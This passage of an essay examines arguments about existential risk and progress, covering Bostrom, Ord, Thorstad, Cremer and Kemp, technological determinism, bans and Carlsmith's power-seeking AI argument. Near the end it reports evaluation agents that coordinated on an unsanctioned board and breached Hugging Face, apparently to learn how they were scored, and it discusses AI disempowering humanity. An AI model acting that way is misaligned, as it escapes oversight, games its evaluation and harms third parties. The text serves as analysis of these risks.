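The time of perils also has to be short. In one of Thorstad's examples, the risk is 20% per century during this period and 0.1% afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to put everything into surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

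So anyone who thinks that existential risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value needs the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad doubts it. He is not convinced that greater wisdom, greater wealth or the settlement of space will bring the risk down, though he sets aside the argument that advanced AI will. He also points out that pessimists think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, which is a reason to expect more powerful technologies to be even more dangerous.

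Sagan presented the time of perils as a stage that civilizations on many worlds may pass through, which is close to the historical assumption about progress. But the calculation only requires the risk to fall, so it would work equally well if humanity became safe by giving up its most dangerous technologies.

### Speed or safety

If a high-technology future would be so valuable, it seems we should hurry towards it. In 2003 Bostrom estimated how much we lose by waiting, which he called "astronomical waste". He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars, each able to support ten billion people. We would then lose 10^23 possible lives for every century we delay settling it, or more than ten trillion per second. If the inhabitants were digital minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

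Yet he concluded that people who want to maximise the number of good lives should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our actions will probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If a future of at least a billion years is at stake, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth at least ten million years of delay. So even someone who accepts the most extravagant estimate of the future has no reason to want technology to advance as fast as possible, and may have good reason to slow it down.

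Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about the value of speeding up progress. Ord imagines all kinds of progress, including in science, the economy and moral norms, arriving a year earlier. Life has generally been getting better, so people in each later year would be better off. But humanity will end one day, and the value of the change depends on whether that end would also come a year earlier.

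Suppose the quality of life would rise from 1 to 10 over ten years and then humanity would end, for a total of 55. If we skip the first year and the end date stays fixed, perhaps because an asteroid is coming, the years are worth 2 to 11 and the total rises to 65. If progress causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that people are bound to invent and use, the end comes a year early, so the years are worth 2 to 10 and the total falls to 54. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where we reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

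Ord's argument is about advancing progress, not about whether progress is better than stasis. He doesn't claim that progress is bad, and he doesn't know which kind of ending is more likely. He objects that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing that it won't shorten humanity's future. He distinguishes bringing progress forward from changing where it leads, which we might do by advancing some kinds relative to others. If advancing everything turned out to be harmful but advancing moral and institutional progress was good, advancing the remaining kinds would be more harmful than advancing everything, and we might have to delay technological, economic and scientific progress.

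The evaluative assumption that technological advance is good therefore doesn't follow from the belief that a distant high-technology future would be good, because a person can want humanity to reach that future eventually and still oppose reaching it quickly.

### The interests of people now alive

Leaving future generations out of the calculation can make faster technological development more attractive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch an AI far more capable than humans, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die anyway unless medicine improves radically.

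In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would lead to rejuvenation medicine that gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, and if it added nothing, no risk would be worth taking.

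Waiting can make the launch safer, but people continue to die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Suppose the initial risk of killing everyone is 50% and researchers can reduce it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is then after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to roughly 19%. After that, another year's delay would do people now alive more harm than good. Launching at that point would be reckless by his 2003 estimate that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

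More elaborate versions of the model allow for discounting, differences in quality of life and faster safety research once the system exists. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

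Critics have still read the paper as a call to hurry. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to a similar worry in an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, saying that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. The person-affecting case for speed depends more on a high-technology future than the cautious case for preventing extinction does, because accepting a 97% risk requires medicine that lets people live for 1,400 years, while the cautious estimate assumes lives of ordinary length.

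### Reasons that don't depend on future numbers

The most obvious reason to prevent extinction is that it would probably kill everyone now alive. With eight billion people on Earth, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Lowering it by 10^−8 saves 80, compared with a hundred million on Bostrom's cautious estimate. This reason alone can justify spending a great deal, but reducing existential risk then has to compete with fighting poverty and disease on probability and cost.

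Counting only the deaths of living people also gives extinction no special status among disasters. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's well-known comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only total extinction would end human history. If we count only the deaths of living people, the difference between peace and the smaller war is greater, because the smaller war kills about 7.9 billion people and the larger one kills another 80 million.

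This changes which risks look most urgent. The superforecasters' 1% chance that natural pathogens will kill at least a tenth of humanity implies at least 8 million expected deaths, while their 0.0018% chance of extinction from the same cause implies about 144,000. Someone who cares only about the living should therefore focus mostly on pandemics that humanity would survive.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a related conclusion from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people to suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two, because only those give existing people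 a complaint. On this view, a nuclear war would be terribly wrong, but extinction would not be wrong if everyone happily decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that this kind of contractualism allows us to give weight to people who might exist, and that a contractualist who wants to ignore them needs a further argument. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, contractualists could have a stronger reason to prevent extinction, without having to add up possible lives as Bostrom does.

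Other philosophers appeal to what people now living care about. Samuel Scheffler, as Knutzen describes his view, thinks we are attached to humanity as a particular form of life with its own culture and history, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. On this view, extinction would destroy what we value, which gives us a reason to prevent it even if there is no further progress, technological or otherwise. Scheffler's central argument allows for culture to stay much the same forever, so it gives us no reason to prevent a plateau.

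Robert Adams, another philosopher whom Bostrom quotes, describes the human future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" to which we owe some loyalty. The project includes our interest in our grandchildren's lives and the survival of particular cultural traditions, as well as the search for scientific knowledge and the hope of a more just and peaceful society. Adams's view therefore makes some room for progress without making advanced technology the goal. A just society whose technology had stopped advancing would preserve much of what he values, though it might limit the search for scientific knowledge.

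Knutzen gives progress a larger role. He develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction would be bad because humanity has important business left to finish. His main example is science, since later generations can build on what earlier ones discovered. He rejects the old belief that progress is guaranteed or that Europe leads it, but he thinks some further cultural development would be good. Someone who saw no value in such development could still accept Scheffler's reason, but not Knutzen's.

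None of these reasons grows stronger in proportion to the number of future people. They could justify strong efforts against a serious threat of extinction, but they don't imply that we should give up saving a million people for a 10^−8 reduction in risk. Cremer and Kemp make a similar point about attempts to support the field with many moral theories at once. A theory may explain why we should worry about extinction without implying that the far future usually matters most.

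These reasons may also outlast the impartial ones. Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, leaving our descendants with a possibly tragic conflict between what they love and what would be best. In his view, the case for survival doesn't depend on how many people are still to come, and it may be strongest when very few are.

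## Does the analysis assume that dangerous technologies will be built regardless?

Most of the risks that existential risk researchers study come from technologies that are immature or don't exist yet, so their warnings depend partly on a forecast that those technologies will be developed. Cremer and Kemp think the field treats this forecast as settled. In their view, its best-known texts describe hazards as if they came from technological progress that is almost autonomous and that politics can hardly influence. If so, the field has neglected the simplest way to avoid a dangerous technology, which is deciding not to build it.

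Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Cremer and Kemp can't tell whether the field's determinism is a belief that nobody can control technology or a wish that nobody should. The difference matters because evidence that bans work ought to persuade someone who thinks they are hopeless, but won't if that person's objection is that they want humanity to reach technological maturity.

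### The technological completion conjecture

The *technological completion conjecture* is the closest the field comes to a general principle of inevitability. Bostrom (2009) states it as a conditional in *The Future of Humanity*: if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

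The idea behind the conjecture is that today's research priorities affect when we get a capability but not whether we get it. If funders neglect a line of research, scientists may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or better instruments and general understanding may eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that people never reach it, however long they try. Or people might continue research indefinitely without ever developing some technology that they could have developed. He also says someone could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before it is complete.

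This is much weaker than hard determinism, the view that technology would follow its course whatever anyone decided. Bostrom thinks that if we could run history again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time and place, or inventions might come only slowly. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it in a particular way, or at all. He avoids the word "progress" for the growth of technological capability because it suggests things are getting better.

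The conjecture also has no deadline. A ban that held for a thousand years and then failed would be consistent with it, so it cannot support an estimate of the risk in this century.

People can easily lose these qualifications when they restate the claim. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* keeps the "if" but omits "important" and "basic", and extends the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Without the "if", this broader claim becomes hard determinism.

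Still, the "if" helps opponents of a particular technology less than it seems to, because it only exempts a world in which research in general stops. If research continued but people permanently refused to make, say, self-replicating weapons, the conjecture would be false, provided such weapons are possible and count as an important basic capability. Someone who believes the conjecture therefore expects every selective ban to fail eventually unless research in general stops. But a permanent general halt at anything like today's level of technology is itself an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definitions. Cremer and Kemp are referring to this when they complain that the field offers only two outcomes, technological maturity or catastrophe.

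Bostrom's 2002 paper contains support for both answers. He writes that economic and technological progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us", since in many places it stood still or went backwards for long periods. But he also writes that when a feasible technology could make a lot of money, "it is probably impossible to prevent it from being developed". That remark is not conditional on research continuing, and it is about the present rather than the very long run, so it supports Cremer and Kemp's charge better than the conjecture does.

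### Competition as the driving force

A determinist needs to explain why people would build something that most of them would rather not have. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has proposed a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed with critics of determinism that technology only opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

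Many groups can ignore a new technology when it first appears. But if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others generally come under pressure to adopt it too, and those that hold out lose resources to those that don't. As this repeats, the technology spreads everywhere, even if most groups did not want it at first.

Japan's rulers had deliberately limited technological development for centuries when the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed steam-powered warships into Tokyo Bay in 1853. The United States forced the country to open itself to trade, and within 15 years Japan was undergoing the Meiji Restoration and rushing to catch up. The case supports Dafoe, but it also shows that a society can limit technology for a very long time while its rivals are far away.

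Most scholars who study technology and society reject determinism, and Cremer and Kemp draw on their work for counterexamples. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. Early factory owners adopted coal-fired steam engines when water mills were still more dependable and efficient, because the engines could run in cities, where many desperate people needed work. The ceremonial engines show that an advantage can go unused for a long time. The move away from water mills is a weaker counterexample to Dafoe's view, because a factory owner with cheap labour has an economic advantage over one without it, so competition still decided the outcome even though it favoured the less efficient source of power.

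Part of the disagreement is about scale. A historian who studies one invention closely will find rival designs, dead ends and choices that could have gone differently. Someone comparing whole centuries will find that transport got faster and weapons got more powerful almost everywhere. Both can be right, since competition may determine the general direction but not the details.

The pressure to adopt new technologies also varies. *Technological Change and the International System* analyses more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries adopted twenty key technologies over the past two centuries. Even after allowing for differences between countries and technologies, the rate of adoption rose and fell in waves. This counts against the idea that technological change is steady, though the data cover only the spread of existing technologies and don't show whether someone will always invent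 the next one.

Competition also favours some dangerous technologies much more than others. A state with better missiles or software can use them to get its way. A virus that would kill its makers along with everyone else has little use except as a threat, so Dafoe's mechanism gives less reason to expect one. Anyone who still expects one has to appeal to accidents, extreme deterrents, or people who don't care about surviving.

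The pressure to keep developing technology lasts only while there are competitors. Bostrom, in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, points out that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere until other countries could invade it or force it to reform. He then imagines a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. With no outside competitor to fear, a singleton could stop a technology for good. An arms control treaty that the great powers trusted might have some of the same effect without a world government.

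Cremer and Kemp consider Dafoe's account more sophisticated than plain determinism, but they object that it leads to the same result because those who accept it still dismiss the option of stopping. Many people in the field may do this, but it doesn't follow from the account. If rivalry drives technology, people can try to reduce the rivalry, whereas they could do nothing if technology advanced by itself. Cremer and Kemp themselves want the field to pay more attention to the political and economic causes of risk.

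Believing that a technology is inevitable can also add to the pressure to build it. When each side builds a weapon because it expects the other to, both expectations come true. Dotson (2015) calls the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism "well recognized" and examines the social processes that make people think certain technologies are unavoidable. If citizens believe they have no choice about a technology, they have little reason to demand a vote on it.

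### Drawing balls from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, none of them black, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because we haven't been especially careful.

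He illustrates this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. But if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any inventive science student could have destroyed a city.

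Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP lasting over a decade, so the term includes events far short of extinction.

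Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilization is doomed, since the world could leave the default condition in time. But he says that if there is a black ball and research continues, we will eventually pull it out, which is very close to the completion conjecture. The hypothesis would be false if there were no black balls, or if humanity could go on doing research forever while avoiding the black ones.

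The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom overlooks that last possibility. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that the urn makes invention look like an essentially random process, when we could try to understand and direct it. Surveillance and policing deal with a dangerous technology only once it has appeared, whereas Ćirković would rather find the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that shows which discoveries lead to which others and where the dangerous branches are. A mechanic routinely finds the one faulty part among a car's tens of thousands because he has a rough map of the whole machine in his head, though the task looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars.

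The objection works against the picture of someone reaching blindly into an urn. Bostrom partly concedes it, suggesting that the balls could have different textures that give some clue to their colour. But his own example doesn't depend on the danger being unforeseen. In his thought experiment, Szilard recognises the danger before anyone has built a bomb, and he still can't stop the technology from being developed. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, and telling them spreads the dangerous idea. If the government bans nuclear physics, the students forced out of their departments will speculate about the reason, and some will guess correctly. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently.

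The hypothesis therefore depends less on randomness than on many people being able to draw from the urn. Ćirković would still face Szilard's dilemma if he published a map of the black balls. His map would help most with technologies that only a few well-funded organisations could build, because those organisations might agree to avoid a branch.

### Bans and differential development

Ćirković quotes Bostrom's verdict that giving up technology in general looks "exceedingly unpromising". Bostrom prefers *differential technological development*, which he proposed in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean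 having defences in place before many independent powers have the means to attack.

Cremer and Kemp have two objections. They doubt that anyone can reliably tell, years or decades in advance, which of several technologies that don't yet exist will be the most dangerous. They also doubt that governments would find it easier to speed up and slow down a whole set of interlinked technologies, worldwide and in the right order, than to ban the worst ones.

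They are right that getting a defence ready before an attack requires some idea of when each will arrive, whereas a ban on nerve gas needs no timetable. But a ban needs foresight too, because someone has to make it wide enough to cover the danger without also stopping work on defences. Research that shows how a virus evades immunity, for example, may also help people design a vaccine. The two policies also overlap, since a ban is an extreme way of slowing something down.

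Bostrom's main argument against relying on bans is that some people will break them. For some technologies this hardly matters. If 95% of manufacturers stop making a chemical that destroys ozone, most of the damage stops. But with a nanobot that can replicate itself in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal".

How serious this is depends on how many actors could break the ban. If each has a 0.1% chance of building the technology in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that a ban holds for T years with n such actors is 0.999^(nT).

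| Capable actors | Chance that the ban holds for 50 years | Average time to the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 100 years |
| 50 | 8% | 20 years |
| 200 | About 1 in 22,000 | 5 years |

The calculation assumes that all of these actors are equally trustworthy, so the ban on 200 of them is hopeless only because there are so many. Real breaches wouldn't be independent, since one country's violation may provoke another's, and good inspections could lower the 0.1%. But the calculation fits the limits Bostrom puts on his own argument. He says a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult in a world of many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, at least for technologies that don't need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. If a technology does need them, there are fewer actors to watch.

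The table also shows that a ban can be worth having even if it will one day fail, because a century's delay gives a long time to prepare a defence. Bostrom would use restrictions in this way. In his 2002 paper, he imagines that a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, and that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than defences against them. He would limit and thoroughly monitor the use of such machines until there were reliable countermeasures. Countries that refused to join would face pressure and, as a last resort, force.

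Cremer and Kemp go too far if they mean that Bostrom never considers stopping a technology, since he would support going to war to stop one. But he treats the stop as temporary and expects the world to have the technology eventually. Cremer and Kemp want the field to consider stopping some technologies permanently, and their complaint is fair on that point.

### The record of restraint

Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as a counterexample to strict technological determinism, which implies that nobody has ever successfully refused a useful technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. In 1976 the ENMOD convention prohibited the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, and it seems to have curtailed further research in the area.

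The example is encouraging, but we can't tell how much of the restraint came from the treaty, because armies may have concluded that rain was an unreliable weapon. A technology that clearly works and that someone badly wants would be a better test of restraint.

Biological weapons are closer to such a test, and the results are mixed. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans their development and stockpiling. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention.

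This is the kind of cheating that Bostrom worries about, and the convention had no inspectors who might have caught it. Yet the breach didn't lead every other member to follow, and it didn't cause a global catastrophe, though it might have with a more contagious and more lethal agent. The Soviet case shows that a great power can break a ban on a large scale without being found out, but bans may still restrain other countries.

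Human cloning looks like a clearer success. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries have since banned the cloning of babies, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. But Dafoe's mechanism wouldn't lead us to expect much cloning anyway, because a country that clones babies gains no military advantage and little economic advantage, and most people who want children have safer ways of having them.

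Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to classify. According to Bostrom, Szilard persuaded some fellow physicists not to publish, then helped alert President Roosevelt, and the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the war, and would have needed only another year or two without the help of spies. At the peak of the Cold War there were 70,000 warheads.

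All of this fits the idea that competition forces states to build dangerous technologies, except that the Manhattan Project continued after the defeat of Germany, the competitor that had been its main justification. People failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but have since limited their spread and use more than a determinist might have predicted. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and only nine states have them, partly because of treaties and efforts against proliferation, and partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are difficult to make.

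A success rate for restraint calculated from cases like these would mean very little. Technologies that people abandoned early were usually never named or studied by historians, so successes are easy to miss. Secret violations, on the other hand, can make failures look like successes. In 1980, someone using public sources could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. The rate also depends on what counts as success, since nuclear weapons are a failure if the aim was to prevent the bomb and a partial success if the aim was to keep most countries from having it. It is also often unclear whether people held back because of a rule or because they had lost interest.

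Even a perfect list of examples of restraint couldn't settle whether the completion conjecture is true, because the conjecture has no deadline. Its defenders can always reply that the restraint hasn't lasted long enough yet. One lasting refusal is enough to refute only the claim that people always build what they can as soon as they can. For policy, it is more useful to know whether restraint can last for fifty or a hundred years. The record gives some grounds for hope when few actors have the means to build a technology or when building it would bring little advantage.

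### Superintelligence "no matter what"

The assumption that dangerous technologies will be built regardless makes the biggest practical difference in arguments about artificial intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help reduce many other risks. It would bring serious dangers of its own, but he described these as "dangers that we will have to face at some point no matter what".

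This argument depends on the words "no matter what". Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe whenever we build it, that it removes all other existential risk if it goes well, and that until then the other risks add up to 0.5% per decade. If we are certain to build it sooner or later, we face the 10% in any case. Building it now gives a total risk of 10%, while building it in a hundred years gives about 14%, so we should hurry. If we can refuse to build it, we can instead face a total risk of only about 5% over the next hundred years, which would take a little over two centuries to reach 10%.

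These numbers are invented. They leave out the benefits of superintelligence, and also the chance that waiting would make it safer, which could justify delay even if we are bound to build it eventually. But they show that this case for hurrying depends on the premise that superintelligence is inevitable. Without that premise, the case needs other support, such as evidence that the remaining risks are very high.

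Cremer and Kemp find a similar assumption in Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century and accepts that slowing or halting its development could reduce the risk. But they say his policy recommendations favour research on aligned AI (AI whose goals fit ours) over delaying, stopping or democratically controlling AI development. They infer that he either regards advanced AI as inevitable or wants it built.

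A less demanding explanation is that research on making AI safe is worth funding if there is a fair chance that someone will build dangerous AI, just as a town can buy fire engines without believing that it is certain to burn down. But this doesn't explain why the research should replace a moratorium, since a government could support both. To justify leaving the moratorium out, Ord would have to argue that it is infeasible or that its drawbacks are too great. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody in the field has properly made that case.

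Some of the people most worried about AI, including the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories don't treat superintelligence as inevitable, so their severe warning about it can't depend on the assumption that it will be built regardless.

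Such a prohibition would be much harder to maintain than one on cloning or weather modification, because advanced AI promises large military and commercial advantages. But training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies and governments can afford. Bostrom thought that the need for large plants of this kind would make a ban easier to enforce. If better methods and cheaper chips bring the cost down, more actors will be able to break the ban, and its chances of holding will fall from those in the table's ten-actor row towards those in the two-hundred-actor row.

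## What do arguments about AI catastrophe assume about future progress?

People who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it quickly usually agree that AI will keep getting more capable. To get from that forecast to catastrophe, an argument needs several further steps, most of them about incentives, engineering and politics.

### Carlsmith's six claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. His argument that such systems pose an existential risk consists of six claims about the period up to 2070, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

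| Claim | Probability | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | AI research keeps advancing |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Nothing further |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that look attractive | 40% | Safety research doesn't catch up |
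| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | Nothing further |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Defences don't catch up |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing about progress, but a judgement of value |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

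Feasibility is the only claim that directly forecasts an advance in AI. Carlsmith thinks that, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress", people will probably be able to build agents that rival or exceed them. We can remove this forecast, as the follow-up survey of superforecasters did with its conditional question. If we suppose that such systems are feasible by 2070, the other five claims multiply to a conditional risk of about 8%.

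The claim about incentives depends on which systems turn out to be useful. Carlsmith expects people to want planning agents because much of what we want done, from running experiments to selling products, seems to require planning. He isn't sure, because translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require it, and a company might replace its chief executive with several narrow systems, such as one to predict earnings and another to check that a plan is legal. Even if the incentives are strong, people could still decide not to build a dangerous system. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent superintelligence is "don't build one". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that people could still control such a system once it existed, so they would have to decide before building it.

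The claim about safety requires progress to be uneven. Someone who thought all fields of knowledge advance together would expect researchers to learn to control these systems about as fast as they learn to build them, and would put the probability well below 40%. Believing in progress across all fields is therefore a reason to reject Carlsmith's argument.

Carlsmith expects early systems to misbehave in ways that people notice, which he calls "warning shots", but he doubts that warnings will be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. The kind of warning Carlsmith expected came in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and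 collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. This is far from disempowering humanity, but it is evidence about how such systems behave, and interpreting it doesn't require a theory of history.

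The last claim is about value. Carlsmith assumes that we should avoid losing power to systems we can no longer control, but not that humans should always keep it. Both transhumanists and people who want technology to stay as it is would object to such a loss.

### What academic papers leave out

Carlsmith discusses at length who would build and deploy these systems and why. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, found that academic papers about uncontrollable AI rarely discuss this. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, for work connecting AI with existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. They found 233 records and removed 45 duplicates, then narrowed the remaining 188 to 110 by reading abstracts and to 81 by reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each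 of the 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

They asked how each paper defined AI and its risks, how it handled dates and probabilities, and which material, institutional and economic conditions it described. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans and judged its progress by games and benchmarks. A sizable share tied the loss of control to consciousness, autonomy or similar properties, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Papers very often calculated probabilities and dates.

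Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions of AI development. They typically presented AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply increase, and left out chips, training data, server farms, investment and politics. Bareis and colleagues name only a few exceptions. Singler examines how stories about an AI apocalypse shape what people expect, and Leggett compares runaway AI to a corporate economy that already pursues returns on capital with little regard for anything else. Thorstad discusses physical and economic limits on growth.

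The review supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint about determinism, but only for one part of the literature. It chose peer-reviewed papers, expecting their arguments to be more rigorous, and acknowledges that other views in the field seem to appear elsewhere. Much of the influential writing on AI risk is in reports, books and blog posts, some of which discuss these conditions at length. Carlsmith considers competition between developers and the number of groups able to build dangerous systems. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, centers on an arms race between the United States and China.

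The search also predates most of the current evidence, so the review can't show whether authors now pay more attention to data centres and chip exports. The coding required interpretation, and the review reports its results as "many papers", "few papers" and "almost no contribution" rather than as counts, so another reader might reach different results. The list of papers is public, so someone could check.

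A paper about how to specify an AI's goals can also leave out the supply of chips without assuming that the supply is endless, so silence isn't always an assumption. But a paper that predicts a date has to consider such limits. Leonard Dung, whose work is in the sample, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. A long shortage of chips or money could make that false, so his argument has to account for the possibility.

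### The singularity hypothesis

Older arguments about AI catastrophe assumed much more about progress than Carlsmith's does. They relied on the *singularity hypothesis*, the idea that AI will learn to improve itself and that its intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it far exceeds ours. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume this. He thinks serious risks could arise even if AI improved gradually, no system improved itself and no single developer got far ahead.

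The growth that the hypothesis requires is extraordinary. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models it does so in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as

rate = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the amount of good research effort going into AI, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a further unit of intelligence requires.

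The two sides disagree about whether AI that improves itself would speed up research faster than further improvements get harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes 12 months. If each doubling makes research three times as fast but the next doubling twice as hard, the second takes 8 months and the third just over 5. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into three years, producing an explosion. If each doubling instead makes research only twice as fast and the next doubling three times as hard, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is still improving itself.

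Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the second. One is that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put much more money and many more people into the research. AI researchers would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries have already been made.

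Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that progress could be so rapid. If a step that nobody can speed up takes a tenth of a process's time, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. AI research depends on mines, factories and power stations as well as software, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

There are also physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and packing more of them together creates heat that is hard to remove. Thorstad adds that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

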